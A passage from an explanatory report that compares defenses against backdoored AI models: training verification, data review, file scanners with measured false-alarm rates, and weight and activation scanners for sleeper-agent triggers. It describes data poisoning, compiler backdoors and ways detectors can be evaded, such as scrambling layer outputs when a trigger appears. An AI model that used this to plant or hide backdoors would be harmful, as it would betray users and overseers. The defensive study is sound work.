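| Repeated or verified training | Weights that don't follow from the stated code, data and random numbers | Poisoned data, altered loss code, a malicious compiler used later |
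| Data review | Poisoned examples that look unusual | Loss code, compilers, data order, random numbers |
| File scanning | Code in model files | Every kind of backdoor |
| Weight scanning | Some backdoors from poisoned data or altered loss code | Compiler backdoors and white-box undetectable ones |

Signing a model helps against an attacker who swaps the file on a download site. But a publisher who unknowingly uses an infected compiler will sign the backdoored model, so the user has to trust the publisher's whole supply chain.

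A second party could check how a model was trained by repeating the training and comparing the weights. This is difficult in practice because results on graphics processors can vary between runs. Alternatively, the trainer can prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed procedure. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The client must also make sure that the random numbers used in training are genuine, for example by supplying them. Otherwise the trainer can prove that it followed the procedure and still deliver a backdoored model. The method doesn't suit a client who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

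Training datasets are too large for people to review in full. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model learned from about 260 million of them. A person who read 10,000 chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Software can filter every document, but it would probably catch long runs of gibberish and miss a harmful example written in ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack that taught a model secret responses without including those responses in the training data.

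### How well file scanners work

File scanners look for dangerous instructions before anyone loads the model. In tests by Qin, Li and colleagues, PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 25.4% of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan. Fickling, which permits only a short list of functions, flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the recently published files "unsafe", and all 21 proved harmless. Most were object detectors from the Ultralytics YOLO family, which call a function that attackers also use.

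Scanners can also fail to return a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups of files.

| Scanner | Malicious groups detected | Harmless groups flagged | Groups without a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |

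ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it returned none for 48 of the malicious groups. ModelAudit caught everything malicious, but only because it flagged nearly everything it scanned. Lan and colleagues built all the files themselves, and many of the harmless ones used unusual instructions, so the false-alarm rates may be lower for ordinary downloads.

Qin, Li and colleagues designed DITTO to reduce false alarms by checking how a file uses each function. DITTO simulates the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps serve to rebuild the model stored in the file. In their benchmark, it detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the malicious files came from known attacks and a new one the researchers devised, not from attackers trying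 to deceive DITTO. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a 0.7% false alarm rate would still produce about seven false alarms for every malicious file it detected.

### How well weight scanners work

Scanning weights for backdoors is harder because weights contain no instructions to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and attention.

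According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that produced a fixed sentence when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the method works best on triggers with fixed wording.

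*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a particular phrase. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that memorised text is little help when the trigger is a topic or a tone, although the paper did not test the full scanner.

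Other tools compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in its experiments. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After an adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A company that downloads a model often doesn't know how its publisher trained it, so false alarms caused by unfamiliar training settings would be a serious problem.

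Testers who can't see the weights can search for triggers by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt, and raised false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent and all models behaved like the average, a tester would need about 106 rounds for a 90% chance of finding a trigger, and a clean model would have about a 16% chance of causing a false alarm over that many rounds. The false-alarm estimate is rough because both false alarms in the study came from the same model.

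A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. In models with planted backdoors, the classifiers ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, sometimes without any examples of the trigger. Clifford and colleagues point out that a malicious compiler could scramble the outputs of a network's layers whenever the trigger appeared, so it could probably evade similar checks on those layers.
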